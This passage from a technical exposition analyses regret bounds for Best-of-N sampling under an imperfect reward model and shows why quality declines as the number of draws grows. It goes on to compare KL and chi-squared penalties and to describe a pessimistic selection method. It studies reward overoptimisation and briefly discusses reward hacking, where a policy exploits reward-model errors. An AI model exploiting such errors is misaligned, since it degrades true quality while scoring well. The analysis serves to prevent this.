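regret ≥ a − N·b.

The good set contributes a²/b to the coverage coefficient. If we set this equal to C, then b = a²/C and the bound becomes a − N·a²/C. It is largest when a = C/(2N), which gives

regret ≥ C/(4N).

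For C = 16 and N = 100, this means a = 0.08, b = 0.0004 and a bound of 0.04, as in the example.

The bound requires N to be at least C/2, because a is a probability. With fewer draws, the comparator can put all its probability on a set with base probability 1/C, and the regret is at least 1 − N/C, which is more than ½. The comparator's other answers add as much as 1 to the coverage coefficient, which is actually about 16.85 in the example. Replacing C/(4N) with (C − 1)/(4N) keeps the total within C and lowers the bound at 100 draws from 0.04 to 0.0375. The base policy must also have a set of answers with roughly the right probability. Unlike Theorem 4.2, this bound has no upper limit on N, because the reward model is perfect.

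How many draws does a method need before it can guarantee a regret of √(C · ε_RM²)? C/(4N) must be no larger than that, so N must be at least about

√C / (4ε_RM),

or 100 in the running example. Theorem 4.2 alone gives only the order of 1/ε_RM. The pessimistic method of Huang and colleagues needs a number of draws of order √C/ε_RM, up to a logarithmic factor. The simpler calculation therefore suggests that its dependence on C is unavoidable as well as its dependence on ε_RM.

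Together, the two lower bounds show when more draws stop being useful. The worst-case regret is at least the larger of ¼√(C · ε_RM²) and roughly C/(4N). In the running example, the first bound is always 0.01, and the second is 0.16 at 25 draws, 0.04 at 100 and 0.01 at 400. Beyond 400 draws, the larger bound comes from the reward model's error, which more draws don't reduce. In general, the two bounds are equal at N = √C/ε_RM, so a better reward model increases the number of draws worth making. If ε_RM fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the first bound would fall to 0.001, but a method would need about 4,000 draws to bring the second down to that level.

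### How far the bounds reach

Because these are worst-case bounds, a problem that is hard for one method may be easy for another. With the sixteen sets, a method that favours the good set has no regret. The adversary also chooses the true reward without regard to the base policy, whereas developers train language models to make good answers more likely. A method that uses this connection between the base policy and the true reward may do better than in the worst case.

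The two bounds also cover different methods. Proposition 2.3 applies to any method that learns nothing further about the true reward, however it produces its answer. The proof of Theorem 4.2 covers only methods that return one of the answers they drew, so it excludes a method that asks the model to combine several drafts into a new answer, which might be one the base policy would almost never produce in a single attempt.

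Proposition 2.3 would not hold for a method that could get new information about the true reward. If the method could measure true rewards precisely, it would find the good set among the sixteen by checking one answer from each. Huang and colleagues suggest future work on methods that explore in this way, using the true reward or a high-quality verifier while they run.

The bounds also apply only to expected true reward. For win rate, Sriraman and Block prove a lower bound of a different form, which involves the excess-mass divergence.

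Even for expected reward, Proposition 2.3 can fail when every answer is either right or wrong, as on a maths benchmark. The proposition relies on hiding small differences in true reward, such as the 0.04 in the example, and right-or-wrong rewards have none. Suppose the base policy is right one time in sixteen and ε_RM is 0.01. A score on the wrong side of ½ has a squared error of at least ¼, so at most 0.04% of the base policy's answers can have such a score. A method that keeps drawing until it finds a score above ½ will therefore return a wrong answer at most 0.0004/0.0629 of the time, or about 0.6%, so its regret is at most about 0.006, lower than the 0.01 in the proposition. More generally, this method's regret is at most 4C·ε_RM², which is smaller than √(C · ε_RM²) when the reward model is accurate enough.

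However, an error of 0.01 is a very high standard for right-or-wrong rewards. A verifier that outputs only 0 or 1 and misjudges 1% of the base policy's answers has an ε_RM of 0.1. If all its mistakes are wrong answers marked as right, they make up about 14% of the answers it approves, because only one in sixteen of the base policy's answers is right.

Squared error can also make a reward model look much worse than it is. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 to the true reward of every answer. Its ε_RM is 0.2, and at C = 16 the expression √(C · ε_RM²) comes to 0.8, yet the model ranks every answer correctly, so Best-of-N would pick the same answers as with the true reward. Offsets like this are common because developers usually train reward models on pairwise comparisons, which don't change when a constant is added to both scores. Subtracting the average difference between r̂ and r* before computing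 the error would remove the offset, but the error would still be far from zero for a reward model that gets the order right and the spacing wrong, for example by scoring true rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Best-of-N returns the same answers with these scores as with the true rewards.

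## Why does Best-of-N first improve and then decline as N grows?

Suppose one in sixteen of the base policy's answers is good, with a true reward of 0.9, and one in 10,000 is worthless, with a true reward of 0. The rest have a true reward of 0.5. The reward model scores every answer correctly except the worthless ones, which it scores at 1. Its mean squared error is 0.0001 × 1² = 0.0001, so ε_RM is 0.01. A comparator that always returns a good answer has a coverage coefficient of 16, as in the running example.

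Best-of-N returns a worthless answer whenever it has drawn one. Otherwise it returns a good answer if it has drawn one of those.

| N | Chance of drawing a good answer | Chance of drawing a worthless answer | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.01% | 0.525 |
| 16 | 64% | 0.2% | 0.756 |
| 90 | 99.7% | 0.9% | 0.891 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 9.5% | 0.814 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 0.331 |
| 30,000 | 100% | 95% | 0.045 |

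The first 90 draws nearly always include a good answer. After that, more draws only make Best-of-N more likely to pick a bad answer that the reward model overrates. At about 5,400 draws, Best-of-N does no better than a single random answer.

The best N here is about 90, where the regret is 0.009, but finding it required full knowledge of the problem. Huang and colleagues ask what Best-of-N can guarantee when we know only the coverage coefficient and the reward-model error.

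### The two terms of the bound

For rewards between 0 and 1, their Theorem 3.1 states that

regret ≲ C · log(1/ε_RM) / N + √(N · ε_RM²),

where ≲ hides a constant factor and N must be at least a constant times C · log(1/ε_RM). We will call C · log(1/ε_RM)/N the search term, because it covers the risk that no draw is good enough. It falls as N grows. The overrating term, √(N · ε_RM²), covers the risk of choosing an answer whose score is too high, and it rises.

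The search term comes from the comparison with rejection sampling, which bounded the regret by E_M + exp(−N(1 − E_M)/M) when the reward model was perfect. With an imperfect reward model, Best-of-N still returns the highest-scoring response in the batch, so the same expression bounds how far its average score can fall below the comparator's. Huang and colleagues replace E_M with the larger C/M and set M a logarithmic factor below N, which makes the exponential negligible and leaves C/N times a logarithm.

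To get from scores to true rewards, we have to account for the reward model's error on both the comparator's answers and the answers Best-of-N returns. The change of measure bounds the error on the comparator's answers by √(C · ε_RM²). Since N is larger than C, the overrating term dominates this bound.

For the answers that Best-of-N returns, we need its own coverage coefficient. Like any rule that picks one of N draws, Best-of-N multiplies no answer's probability by more than N. The average of these multipliers over its own answers, which is its coverage coefficient, is therefore at most N as well. The change of measure then gives

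average error on the answers Best-of-N returns ≤ √(N · ε_RM²).

Few answers get the full factor of N. If ties are rare and an answer outscores a share u of the base policy's answers, Best-of-N multiplies its probability by about N·u^(N−1), which is close to N only at the very top of the ranking. Averaging this factor over the answers that Best-of-N returns gives N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) bounds a related divergence, which gives the same value and also covers ties. Using N/2 instead of N could reduce the overrating term by a factor of √2.

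### Tuning N

Here are the two terms for the running example, without the logarithm.

| N | Search term, C/N | Overrating term, √(N · ε_RM²) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 137 | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.234 |
| 217 | 0.074 | 0.147 | 0.221 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.316 | 0.332 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1 | 1.002 |

Huang and colleagues choose N by making the two terms equal, which happens at N = (C/ε_RM)^(2/3), or about 137. The exact minimum of the sum is at 217, but it is barely lower. At N = 137 each term is about 0.12. In general, each is

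(C · ε_RM²)^(1/3).

The general limit for any selection method, up to constants, is √(C · ε_RM²), or 0.04 here. The ratio of the Best-of-N bound to this limit grows as reward models improve. When the reward-model error falls by a factor of 100, to 0.0001, the general limit falls by the same factor, to 0.0004, but each term of the Best-of-N bound falls only by a factor of about 22, to 0.0054.

These figures show only how the guarantee scales, because they leave out the constants and logarithms from the proof. With those included, the bound for the running example is lowest when N is about 1,050. Its value there is 0.58, which is of little use because rewards only go up to 1.

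A more direct calculation, which is not in the paper by Huang and colleagues, gives a better number. Take any threshold score, and let b be the base probability of the answers that score above it. Best-of-N returns one of them with probability 1 − (1 − b)^N. The comparator does so with probability at most √(C · b), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Once N is at least about three times C, the comparator's probability exceeds that of Best-of-N by at most about C/(4N), whatever b is. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the same limit on the difference in average score. Adding the reward model's errors on both sets of answers, we get

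regret ≤ about C/(4N) + √(C · ε_RM²) + √(N · ε_RM²/2).

At N = 109 this is 0.037 + 0.040 + 0.074, or about 0.15. There is no longer a logarithm, and the search term now matches the lower bound of roughly C/(4N) for every method that returns one of its draws.

### The decline is real

Theorem 3.2 gives a lower bound on the regret that also grows with N, so the rise in the upper bound isn't just a result of looseness. For any reward-model error up to ¼ and essentially any N, there is a problem with a coverage coefficient of constant order, up to logarithms, in which the regret of Best-of-N is at least of order √(N · ε_RM²). This growth must stop once the regret reaches the full range of rewards.

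The proof uses a set of overrated answers that is just common enough for N draws to find. Give the set a base probability of 3/N. All N draws miss it with probability (1 − 3/N)^N, which is below 5%, so if these answers have the highest scores, Best-of-N returns one about 95% of the time. Mistakes on such a rare set add little to the average error. If the reward model overrates the set by Δ and is right about everything else, then ε_RM² = Δ² × 3/N, so

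Δ = ε_RM × √(N/3).

With an average error of 0.01, the overrating can be 0.1 at N = 300, about 0.32 at N = 3,000 and 1 at N = 30,000. An overrating of 1 means a worthless answer gets a perfect score. This happens in the opening example, where the worthless answers have a base probability of 3/30,000.

Good coverage doesn't prevent this decline. Even when the comparator is the base policy itself, which has the lowest possible coverage coefficient of 1, Best-of-N can still do worse. In the opening example, a single random draw has an expected reward of 0.525, while Best-of-N with N = 30,000 has an expected reward of 0.045.

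The theorem constructs a different problem for each N, so it leaves open whether the regret can keep growing within a single problem. It can, if the reward model's mistakes are spread over sets of different rarity. Suppose that ordinary answers are worth 1 and that there are five sets of worse ones:

| Base probability of the set | True reward |
|---|---|
| 0.00512 | 0.9375 |
| 0.00128 | 0.875 |
| 0.00032 | 0.75 |
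| 0.00008 | 0.5 |
| 0.00002 | 0 |

The reward model scores everything at almost exactly 1, with very slightly higher scores for the rarer sets. Each set is four times rarer than the one above it and overrated by twice as much, so each adds 0.00002 to the mean squared error. The total is 0.0001, so ε_RM is again 0.01.

Best-of-N always returns the rarest kind of answer it has drawn, so its expected true reward falls gradually as N grows and rarer, worse answers turn up. It is 0.999 with one draw, 0.95 with 100, 0.81 with 1,000, 0.50 with 10,000 and 0.07 with 100,000.

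### Why no choice of N is good enough

The second part of Theorem 3.2 shows that choosing N carefully is not enough to avoid this trouble. For every N, there is a problem with a coverage coefficient of constant order, up to logarithms, in which Best-of-N has regret of at least order ε_RM^(2/3), again up to logarithms. The optimal rate for such problems is ε_RM.

The argument gives the adversary a choice between two problems:

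- If N is below ε_RM^(−2/3), the adversary hides the good answers. In the construction where w doubles from each answer to the next, any method with N draws has a regret of at least order 1/N, which is then at least ε_RM^(2/3).
- If N is above ε_RM^(−2/3), the adversary plants an overrated set. The regret is then at least of order ε_RM × √N, which is also at least ε_RM^(2/3).

For C = 16, ε_RM = 0.01 and N = 80 draws, the lower bound for hidden answers, (C − 1)/(4N), is 0.047. The overrated set gives 0.95 × 0.01 × √(80/3), or 0.049. Hidden answers cause more regret with fewer draws, and overrated ones cause more with more draws. So for any N fixed in advance, some problem has a regret of nearly 0.05 or more.

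A larger N makes Best-of-N more likely to find a good answer, but it also raises the limit on how much Best-of-N can multiply the probability of an incorrectly scored answer. Huang and colleagues therefore describe N as a weak regulariser, where a regulariser is anything that keeps a method close to the base policy.

In the running example, though, the worst-case regret is between 0.047 and 0.15 for a well-tuned Best-of-N and between 0.01 and 0.08 for the best possible method. The constants in the bounds make these ranges overlap, so the bounds prove that Best-of-N is worse as the reward-model error goes to zero, but not at these particular values.

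Theorem 3.2 also applies when N is chosen without knowing where the reward model is wrong. A developer who can check true rewards on some test prompts could do better by trying several values of N. But the best N differs between prompts, and Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know at which N the decline begins for a given prompt.

### When the largest ratio is small

Best-of-N has a much better guarantee when the uniform coverage coefficient, C_∞, is small. In Theorem 3.4, Huang and colleagues prove that for N of at least C_∞ and rewards between 0 and 1,

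regret ≲ exp(−N/C_∞) + √(N · ε_RM²).

The overrating term is the same, but the search term now falls exponentially in N. If the comparator never multiplies a probability by more than C_∞, we can set M = C_∞ in the rejection-sampling bound. The excess mass E_M is then zero, so the search term depends only on the chance that the sampler rejects every draw.

A small number of draws therefore makes the search term negligible, before the overrating term has grown much. Setting N = C_∞ · log(1/ε_RM) gives a regret of order

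√(C_∞ · ε_RM² · log(1/ε_RM)).

For C_∞ = 16 and ε_RM = 0.01, this N is 74. The search term is 0.010 and the overrating term is 0.086, so the sum is 0.096, less than half of the 0.221 that Theorem 3.1 gives at its best N. If C is also 16, this bound exceeds the general limit only by constant factors and the square root of the logarithm, which is about 2.1 here. Best-of-N is then close to optimal if N is tuned, but it still declines when N is too large. In the opening example, which also has C_∞ = 16, it fails at N = 30,000.

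On tasks where answers are either right or wrong, C and C_∞ are equal if the comparator is the base policy restricted to its correct answers. Huang and colleagues therefore expect a tuned Best-of-N to be hard to beat on such tasks.

We can say more about these tasks by counting mistakes directly. Let the base policy be right one time in sixteen. Recall that answers scored on the wrong side of ½ have a base probability of at most 4ε_RM², or 0.0004 here. If the N draws include a correct answer and none of these misjudged ones, Best-of-N returns a correct answer. Its regret is therefore at most

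(15/16)^N + 4N · ε_RM²,

which is 0.038 at N = 79. This is well below 0.096, but it requires a very accurate reward model.

When the reward model isn't highly accurate, whether Best-of-N declines depends on the form of the scores. The verifier that outputs only 0 or 1 and wrongly approves 1% of the base policy's answers doesn't cause a decline if ties are broken at random. Best-of-N then returns a random approved answer whenever it has drawn at least one. As N grows, its accuracy rises from 6% to 86%, the share of approved answers that are correct, and stays there. Accuracy would decline only if the reward model scored some wrong answers above the right ones, and this verifier at most gives them equal scores.

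Theorem 3.4 is of little use when a few answers have very large ratios. In the construction where w doubles, stopping the doubling after 20 answers gives a coverage coefficient of about 7.7 but a uniform coverage coefficient of about a million. Following Theorem 3.4 would mean drawing nearly five million answers, which would put the overrating term far above 1. Huang and colleagues expect such large gaps to be typical of language models, which compute probabilities by exponentiating their internal scores. A modest change in those scores can multiply the probability of some answers by a very large factor.

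A large C_∞ can also make an easy problem look hard. For the rare-answer comparator, whose C_∞ is 1,000, Theorem 3.4 requires about 4,600 draws and has an overrating term of 0.68, even though a single random draw comes within 0.01 of the comparator's expected reward. Huang and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that uses the excess-mass divergence, which lets us ignore the rare answer with only a small loss. With M = 1 and six draws, the terms in this version that depend on M or N total less than 0.04.

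### Why KL divergence does not reveal the decline

Researchers often plot Best-of-N's performance against its KL divergence from the base policy, as Gao and colleagues did. They usually calculate the divergence with the formula log N − (N − 1)/N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence.

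Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the better answer with probability 1 − 1/2^N, so its divergence from the base policy never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The formula gives 5.9 at N = 1,000, and its value keeps growing with N.

The formula is accurate when every answer has a different score and the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the draws. If no answer has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. For N = 1,000 and δ = 10^−9, that is 0.002. The formula is much less accurate on prompts with one dominant answer. When they tested a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on "What is the capital of France?", using the answer's own likelihood as the reward, the formula was already noticeably too high at about 20 draws. Plots that use the formula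 therefore overstate how far Best-of-N has moved from the base policy, and the true trade-off between performance and divergence is at least as good as the plots show.

But even the exact divergence cannot show whether Best-of-N is improving or declining, because it does not depend on the true reward. If the rare answers with a score of 1 in the opening example really were worth 1, Best-of-N would still return the same answers with the same probabilities, because the base policy and the scores would be unchanged. At N = 30,000, its KL divergence is about 8.7 in both versions, but the expected true reward is 0.045 if the rare answers are worthless and 0.995 if they are worth 1.

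The win rate under the reward model also doesn't reveal errors in the reward model. Beirami and colleagues show that Best-of-N beats a random answer from the base policy with probability at most N/(N + 1), and that it approaches this limit when repeated answers are rare. But these comparisons count the answer with the higher score as the winner, so when the score is wrong, the win rate can keep rising while the true reward falls.

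KL divergence also grows too slowly to track the worst-case risk. Between N = 137 and N = 30,000, the KL formula rises from 3.9 to 9.3, while the limit on the coverage coefficient of Best-of-N, N²/(2N − 1), rises from about 69 to about 15,000. The reward model's possible error on the returned answers scales with the square root of this coefficient, so it grows by a factor of about 15, compared with 2.4 for the KL divergence.

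A limit on KL divergence alone would also allow far more damage than Best-of-N can do. If a set of worthless answers again has base probability 0.0001, a policy with a KL divergence of 3.9 could return one of them about half the time. Best-of-137, whose divergence is at most 3.9, does so at most 1.4% of the time, because it cannot multiply any probability by more than 137.

Gao and colleagues fit a curve in √KL that captures the decline. They computed KL from N alone, so their horizontal axis is N on a different scale and would be the same for a perfect reward model. The information about the decline is therefore in the fitted constants α and β, which they could estimate only because they had a gold reward model to stand in for the true reward.

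## How does pessimistic selection prevent the decline?

Best-of-N declines because N controls both how widely it searches and how much it can multiply the probability of an overrated answer. Huang, Block and colleagues avoid this by adding a second parameter, β, which limits the multiplication directly, so N can still grow. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, strongly favours an answer only when its score is high enough to justify the risk that it is wrong. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning.

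### Choosing from a fixed record

In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns how to act from a fixed record of past decisions, without trying anything new. Suppose a hospital's records show that 60% of the 1,000 patients who took drug A recovered, as did both of the two patients who took drug B. Drug B has the higher observed recovery rate, but at 95% confidence its true rate could be as low as 22%, compared with 57% for drug A. A pessimistic learner compares these lower limits and picks drug A.

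Jin, Yang and Wang, in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020), and Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), contributed to the theory of this rule in simple settings. Its main benefit is that it requires less of the data, because its guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the comparator. A greedy learner, which picks whatever looks best, generally needs data that cover every policy it might pick, since a badly covered policy could look better than it is.

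For language models, the record consists of the answers that people labelled to train the reward model. If those answers came from the base policy, an answer that the base policy rarely gives is like drug B. It is difficult to measure how uncertain each score is. Pessimistic algorithms for simple settings can compute this uncertainty exactly, but general-purpose ones are impractical for large networks.

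### A chi-squared penalty during training

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) developed a practical version for training in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They asked whether reward hacking happens because the labelled data contain too little information or because existing algorithms use the data badly, and concluded that the algorithms are at least part of the cause.

The usual training objective is the policy's average score minus β times its KL divergence from the base policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which is the coverage coefficient up to a constant shift and scale. This choice makes sense because the change of measure limits the reward model's average error on a policy π's answers to √(C_π · ε_RM²). The policy's coverage coefficient, C_π, therefore measures how uncertain its average score is, without requiring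 uncertainty estimates for individual answers.

A new method, χPO, applies the penalty through a small change to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on ranked pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO treats β log w(y) as the trained model's implied reward for answer y, where w(y) is the ratio of the trained model's probability of y to the base policy's. It then adjusts the model until these implied rewards fit the human rankings. χPO uses β(w(y) + log w(y)) instead. With β = 0.1, an answer that is 100 times as likely as under the base policy has an implied reward of 0.46 under DPO and about 10.5 under χPO. Fitting the same rankings therefore takes a much smaller shift in probability under χPO.

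The formula keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the link between rewards and probabilities that DPO relies on. Adding some KL penalty keeps every probability positive, and its weight can be very small without changing the guarantee.

With n labelled pairs and a well-chosen β, the regret of χPO is at most of order √(C/n), ignoring factors for the range of rewards and the size of the model class. The proof assumes that the model class contains the optimal policy for the penalised objective. Plain DPO has no such guarantee, because its regret can depend on the worst-covered policy that training could produce.

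### The same penalty without training

InferenceTimePessimism applies the chi-squared penalty to one prompt at a time and leaves the model's weights alone. Its target is the policy π that maximises

E[r̂(y)] − (β/2) · C_π, with y drawn from π.

To find this policy, consider moving a little probability onto answer y. The gain per unit of probability is r̂(y), and the penalty rises by β · w(y), so the net value of the move is r̂(y) − β · w(y). At the optimum, this net value must be the same for every answer that has any probability, since otherwise moving probability from one to another would help. If we call the common value λ, then

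w(y) = relu((r̂(y) − λ)/β),

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Answers that score below λ get no probability. Above λ, the ratio grows in proportion to the score. The value of λ follows from the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, which means that w must average 1 over the base policy's answers.

Suppose four equally likely answers have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and β is 0.2. Then λ is 0.4, and the target policy is as follows.

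| Score | Base probability | Ratio w | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |

The average score is 0.9 and the coverage coefficient is 2.5, so the objective is 0.9 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.65. Always returning the top answer would raise the average score to 1.0, but it would also raise the coverage coefficient to 4, which lowers the objective to 0.60. A larger β spreads the probability more widely across the answers. At β = 0.5, all four answers have some probability, with 0.475 on the top one. At β = 0.1 or below, the top answer gets all the probability.

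For a real language model, nobody can list all the answers, so the algorithm has to estimate λ. It works in three steps.

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Treat each drawn answer as having probability 1/N and find the λ that makes w average 1 over the batch.
3. Draw up to N fresh answers, accepting each with probability w(y)/M, and return the first one accepted. M is (R_max − λ)/β, the ratio that an answer with the highest possible score would have.

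In the second step, the algorithm sorts the scores and first computes λ as if every answer kept some probability. In the example, this gives λ = 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35, where 0.55 is the average score. The answer with the lowest score, 0.2, would then have a negative ratio, so the algorithm drops it and solves again, which gives λ = 0.4. The answer that scores 0.4 now has a ratio of exactly zero, and dropping it too leaves λ unchanged. Sorting is the slowest part, but it takes negligible time compared with generating the answers.

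The third step is rejection sampling. In the example M is 3, so the sampler always accepts an answer that scores 1.0, accepts one that scores 0.6 a third of the time, and rejects the other two. It needs three draws on average. If it rejects all N answers, it returns one more random draw from the base policy. In their experiments, Huang, Block and colleagues halved the number of draws by reusing the first batch for the third step. They used Best-of-N when the sampler accepted nothing.

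The algorithm penalises answers for being rare without using the probabilities π_ref(y | x), because the batch provides the information it needs. If only a few of the drawn answers have high scores, giving them most of the probability would require a large ratio, and the formula allows a large ratio only when the score is far above λ.

### Why overrated answers do limited damage

Best-of-N with 30,000 draws can multiply an answer's probability by nearly 30,000, even if its score is only slightly higher than the others. Under the chi-squared penalty with β = 0.0025, multiplying an answer's probability by 40 requires a score 0.1 above λ, and multiplying it by 400 requires a score 1 above λ. An adversary must therefore overrate a set of bad answers substantially to make the method favour them. But for a fixed reward-model error, only a very rare set of answers can be overrated that much.

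The next table shows how these effects balance when all ordinary answers have the same score and true reward, and one set of bad answers has scores above this level and true rewards the same amount below it. In each row, ε_RM is 0.01. The last two columns give the expected loss compared with returning an ordinary answer.

| Base probability of the bad set | Distance above and below | Best-of-N | Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.0025 |
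|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.048 (N = 300) | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.150 (N = 3,000) | 0.010 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.475 (N = 30,000) | 0.010 |

The loss under the penalty is about ε_RM²/(4β) in every row, however the adversary trades rarity against the size of the error. The figures in the last column apply when there are enough draws to sample accurately from the target policy, and further draws do not increase them.

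The penalty also works in the example that opened the discussion of Best-of-N's decline, where one answer in sixteen is worth 0.9, one in 10,000 is worthless but scores 1, and the rest are worth 0.5. With β = 0.0025, λ is about 0.86. Good answers have a ratio of 15.9 and worthless ones a ratio of 56, so the method returns a good answer 99.4% of the time and a worthless one 0.6%. The expected true reward is 0.895, slightly better than the 0.891 that Best-of-N reached with 90 draws.

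Pessimism can lower the quality of the returned answers when the scores are right. Suppose one sixteenth of the answers score 0.02 above all the others and really are better by that much. With β = 0.0025, the method returns one of these better answers only 53% of the time, so average quality is about 0.009 lower than if it always did. The loss disappears once the advantage reaches 0.04, because the method then always returns one of the better answers.

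### The guarantee

Theorem 4.1 of Huang, Block and colleagues combines these costs. For rewards between 0 and 1, any β > 0 and any N of at least a constant times (1/β) · log(1/(β · ε_RM)),

regret ≲ √(C · ε_RM²) + β · C + ε_RM²/β.

N appears in the theorem's condition but not in its bound. The bound's first term is the reward model's possible error on the comparator's answers, the second is the loss from holding back when the scores are right, and the third is the loss from overrated answers. Like the earlier lower bounds, the theorem concerns expected true reward, and the method looks weaker when measured by win rate.

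In the proof for the exact target policy, we split the regret into the same three parts as before. Let C_π̂ be the method's own coverage coefficient.

- The comparator's true reward exceeds its score by at most √(C · ε_RM²), by the change of measure.
- The comparator's score exceeds the method's by at most (β/2) · C − (β/2) · C_π̂, because the method maximises the penalised objective and so does at least as well on it as the comparator.
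- The method's score exceeds its true reward by at most √(C_π̂ · ε_RM²), again by the change of measure. This is in turn at most (β/2) · C_π̂ + ε_RM²/(2β), because the square of √(β · C_π̂) − ε_RM/√β cannot be negative.

When we add the parts, the two terms with C_π̂ cancel, leaving

regret ≤ √(C · ε_RM²) + (β/2) · C + ε_RM²/(2β).

The penalty offsets the reward model's error on the method's own answers, however far those answers are from the base policy. The corresponding proof for Best-of-N has no term that offsets this error, so it remains in the bound as √(N · ε_RM²). The rest of the proof of Theorem 4.1 shows that estimating λ and drawing finitely many samples add only a little regret.

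A smaller β reduces the loss from holding back but increases the damage from overrated answers. The next table shows this for the running example, where the first term of the theorem is always 0.04. The last column gives the order of the number of draws needed, ignoring the logarithm.

| β | β · C | ε_RM²/β | 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 | 0.004 | 40 |
| 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 400 |
| 0.00025 | 0.004 | 0.4 | 4,000 |

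The two terms are equal at β = ε_RM/√C, which is 0.0025 here. All three terms then each equal √(C · ε_RM²), or 0.04, so the regret has the same order as the lower bound for any selection method. With the constants from the short proof above, the total is 0.08.

At this β, the method needs on the order of √C/ε_RM = 400 draws, up to a logarithmic factor. The lower bound from hidden good answers was 100 draws, so no method that returns one of its draws can do much better in the worst case. A tuned Best-of-N uses about 137 draws, and the gap between the two methods' draw counts widens as the reward model becomes more accurate. At ε_RM = 0.0001, Best-of-N uses about 2,900 draws to reach a regret of order 0.0054, while the pessimistic method uses about 40,000 to reach 0.0004.

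The figure of 400 shows how the number of draws scales and is not a recommended setting. With the constants in the published proof, the theorem would require about 280,000 draws in the running example and would guarantee a regret of at most 0.13. Some problems need far fewer draws. In the example with one good answer in sixteen, M is only 56, so if λ is known, 400 draws are enough for the sampler to accept an answer more than 99.9% of the time.

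### Why a KL penalty is not enough

If a KL penalty replaces the chi-squared one, the optimal ratio w(y) is proportional to exp(r̂(y)/β) and can reach about exp(R_max/β), whereas the chi-squared ratio reaches at most about R_max/β. At β = 0.0025, these limits are roughly 10^174 and 400. Rejection sampling needs about as many draws as the largest ratio, so the KL version is impossible to run at this β unless the scores vary very little.

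A larger β makes the KL version practical to run but doesn't fix its regret. Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct a training problem with n labelled pairs in which the comparator at most doubles any answer's probability. With constant probability, the labels include neither of two rare answers, one good and one bad, so the data don't distinguish them. If β is below 1/(2 log n), the KL-trained policy can put too much probability on the bad answer, and its regret does not shrink as n grows. If β is larger, the policy is too cautious on a different prompt, and its regret is at least of order 1/log n, a bound that only halves when the number of labels is squared. χPO's regret on the same problem is of order 1/√n, which shrinks much faster.

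Their construction uses two prompts that share one β, but the same conflict can arise within a single prompt. Suppose half of the base policy's answers are worth 0.55 and nearly all the rest are worth 0.50, and both groups are scored correctly. The remaining answers, which have total base probability ε_RM², are worth 0 but get a score of 1. The comparator returns only answers worth 0.55, so C is 2. The table gives the regret of a random draw, of the KL policy with its best β, and of the chi-squared policy with β = ε_RM/√C.

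| ε_RM | Random draw | KL, best β | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.0036 |
| 0.0001 | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.000035 |

In the first row, even the best KL policy is barely better than a random draw. Avoiding the worthless answers requires a β of about 0.15, and with a β that large the policy favors 0.55 over 0.50 only slightly. Reducing the reward-model error by a factor of 100 roughly halves the KL policy's regret, but it reduces the chi-squared policy's regret by a factor of about 100.

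The KL penalty grows too slowly as answers become rarer. As we saw with the hard comparators, a rare answer adds to the KL divergence only through the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its base probability. It adds to the coverage coefficient, and so to the chi-squared penalty, through the ratio itself. The reward model's possible squared error on such an answer also grows in inverse proportion to its base probability, so the chi-squared penalty grows in step with the risk.

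### Can performance still fall?

Huang, Block and colleagues call their method scaling-monotonic because, for a fixed β, the guarantee holds for every N above the required minimum. They acknowledge that the true reward can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but not below that level.

The last row of the table of overrated answers shows how this can happen. In that row, ordinary answers have a true reward of 0.5 and a score of 0.5, and one answer in 10,000 is worthless but scores 1. With N = 1, the sampler nearly always rejects its one draw and returns a fresh random answer, so the expected true reward is almost exactly 0.5. As N grows, the method gets closer to its target policy, which returns a worthless answer 2% of the time. The expected reward falls to 0.49 and stays there, whereas the expected reward of Best-of-N falls towards 0. The short proof above, with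 the base policy as the comparator, shows that the target policy's expected reward is at most about 0.03 below that of a random draw.

Choosing β is a bigger problem. The best value, ε_RM/√C, depends on the reward-model error and the comparator's coverage coefficient, both of which vary by prompt and are usually unknown. If only ε_RM is known, setting β = ε_RM gives a bound of order C · ε_RM for every comparator. In the running example, this is 0.16, compared with 0.04 for the best β. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove the equivalent result for training. They also show that, in one version of their setting, a single β can achieve the better rate for all comparators, but it is unclear how to find that β from data.

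A badly chosen β can be as harmful as a badly chosen N. In the running example, the three terms of Theorem 4.1 add up to 0.44 when β is ten times too small, while the two terms of the Best-of-N bound add up to 0.38 when N is ten times too large, at 1,370. As β approaches zero, the target policy returns the highest-scoring answer, as Best-of-N does with unlimited draws.

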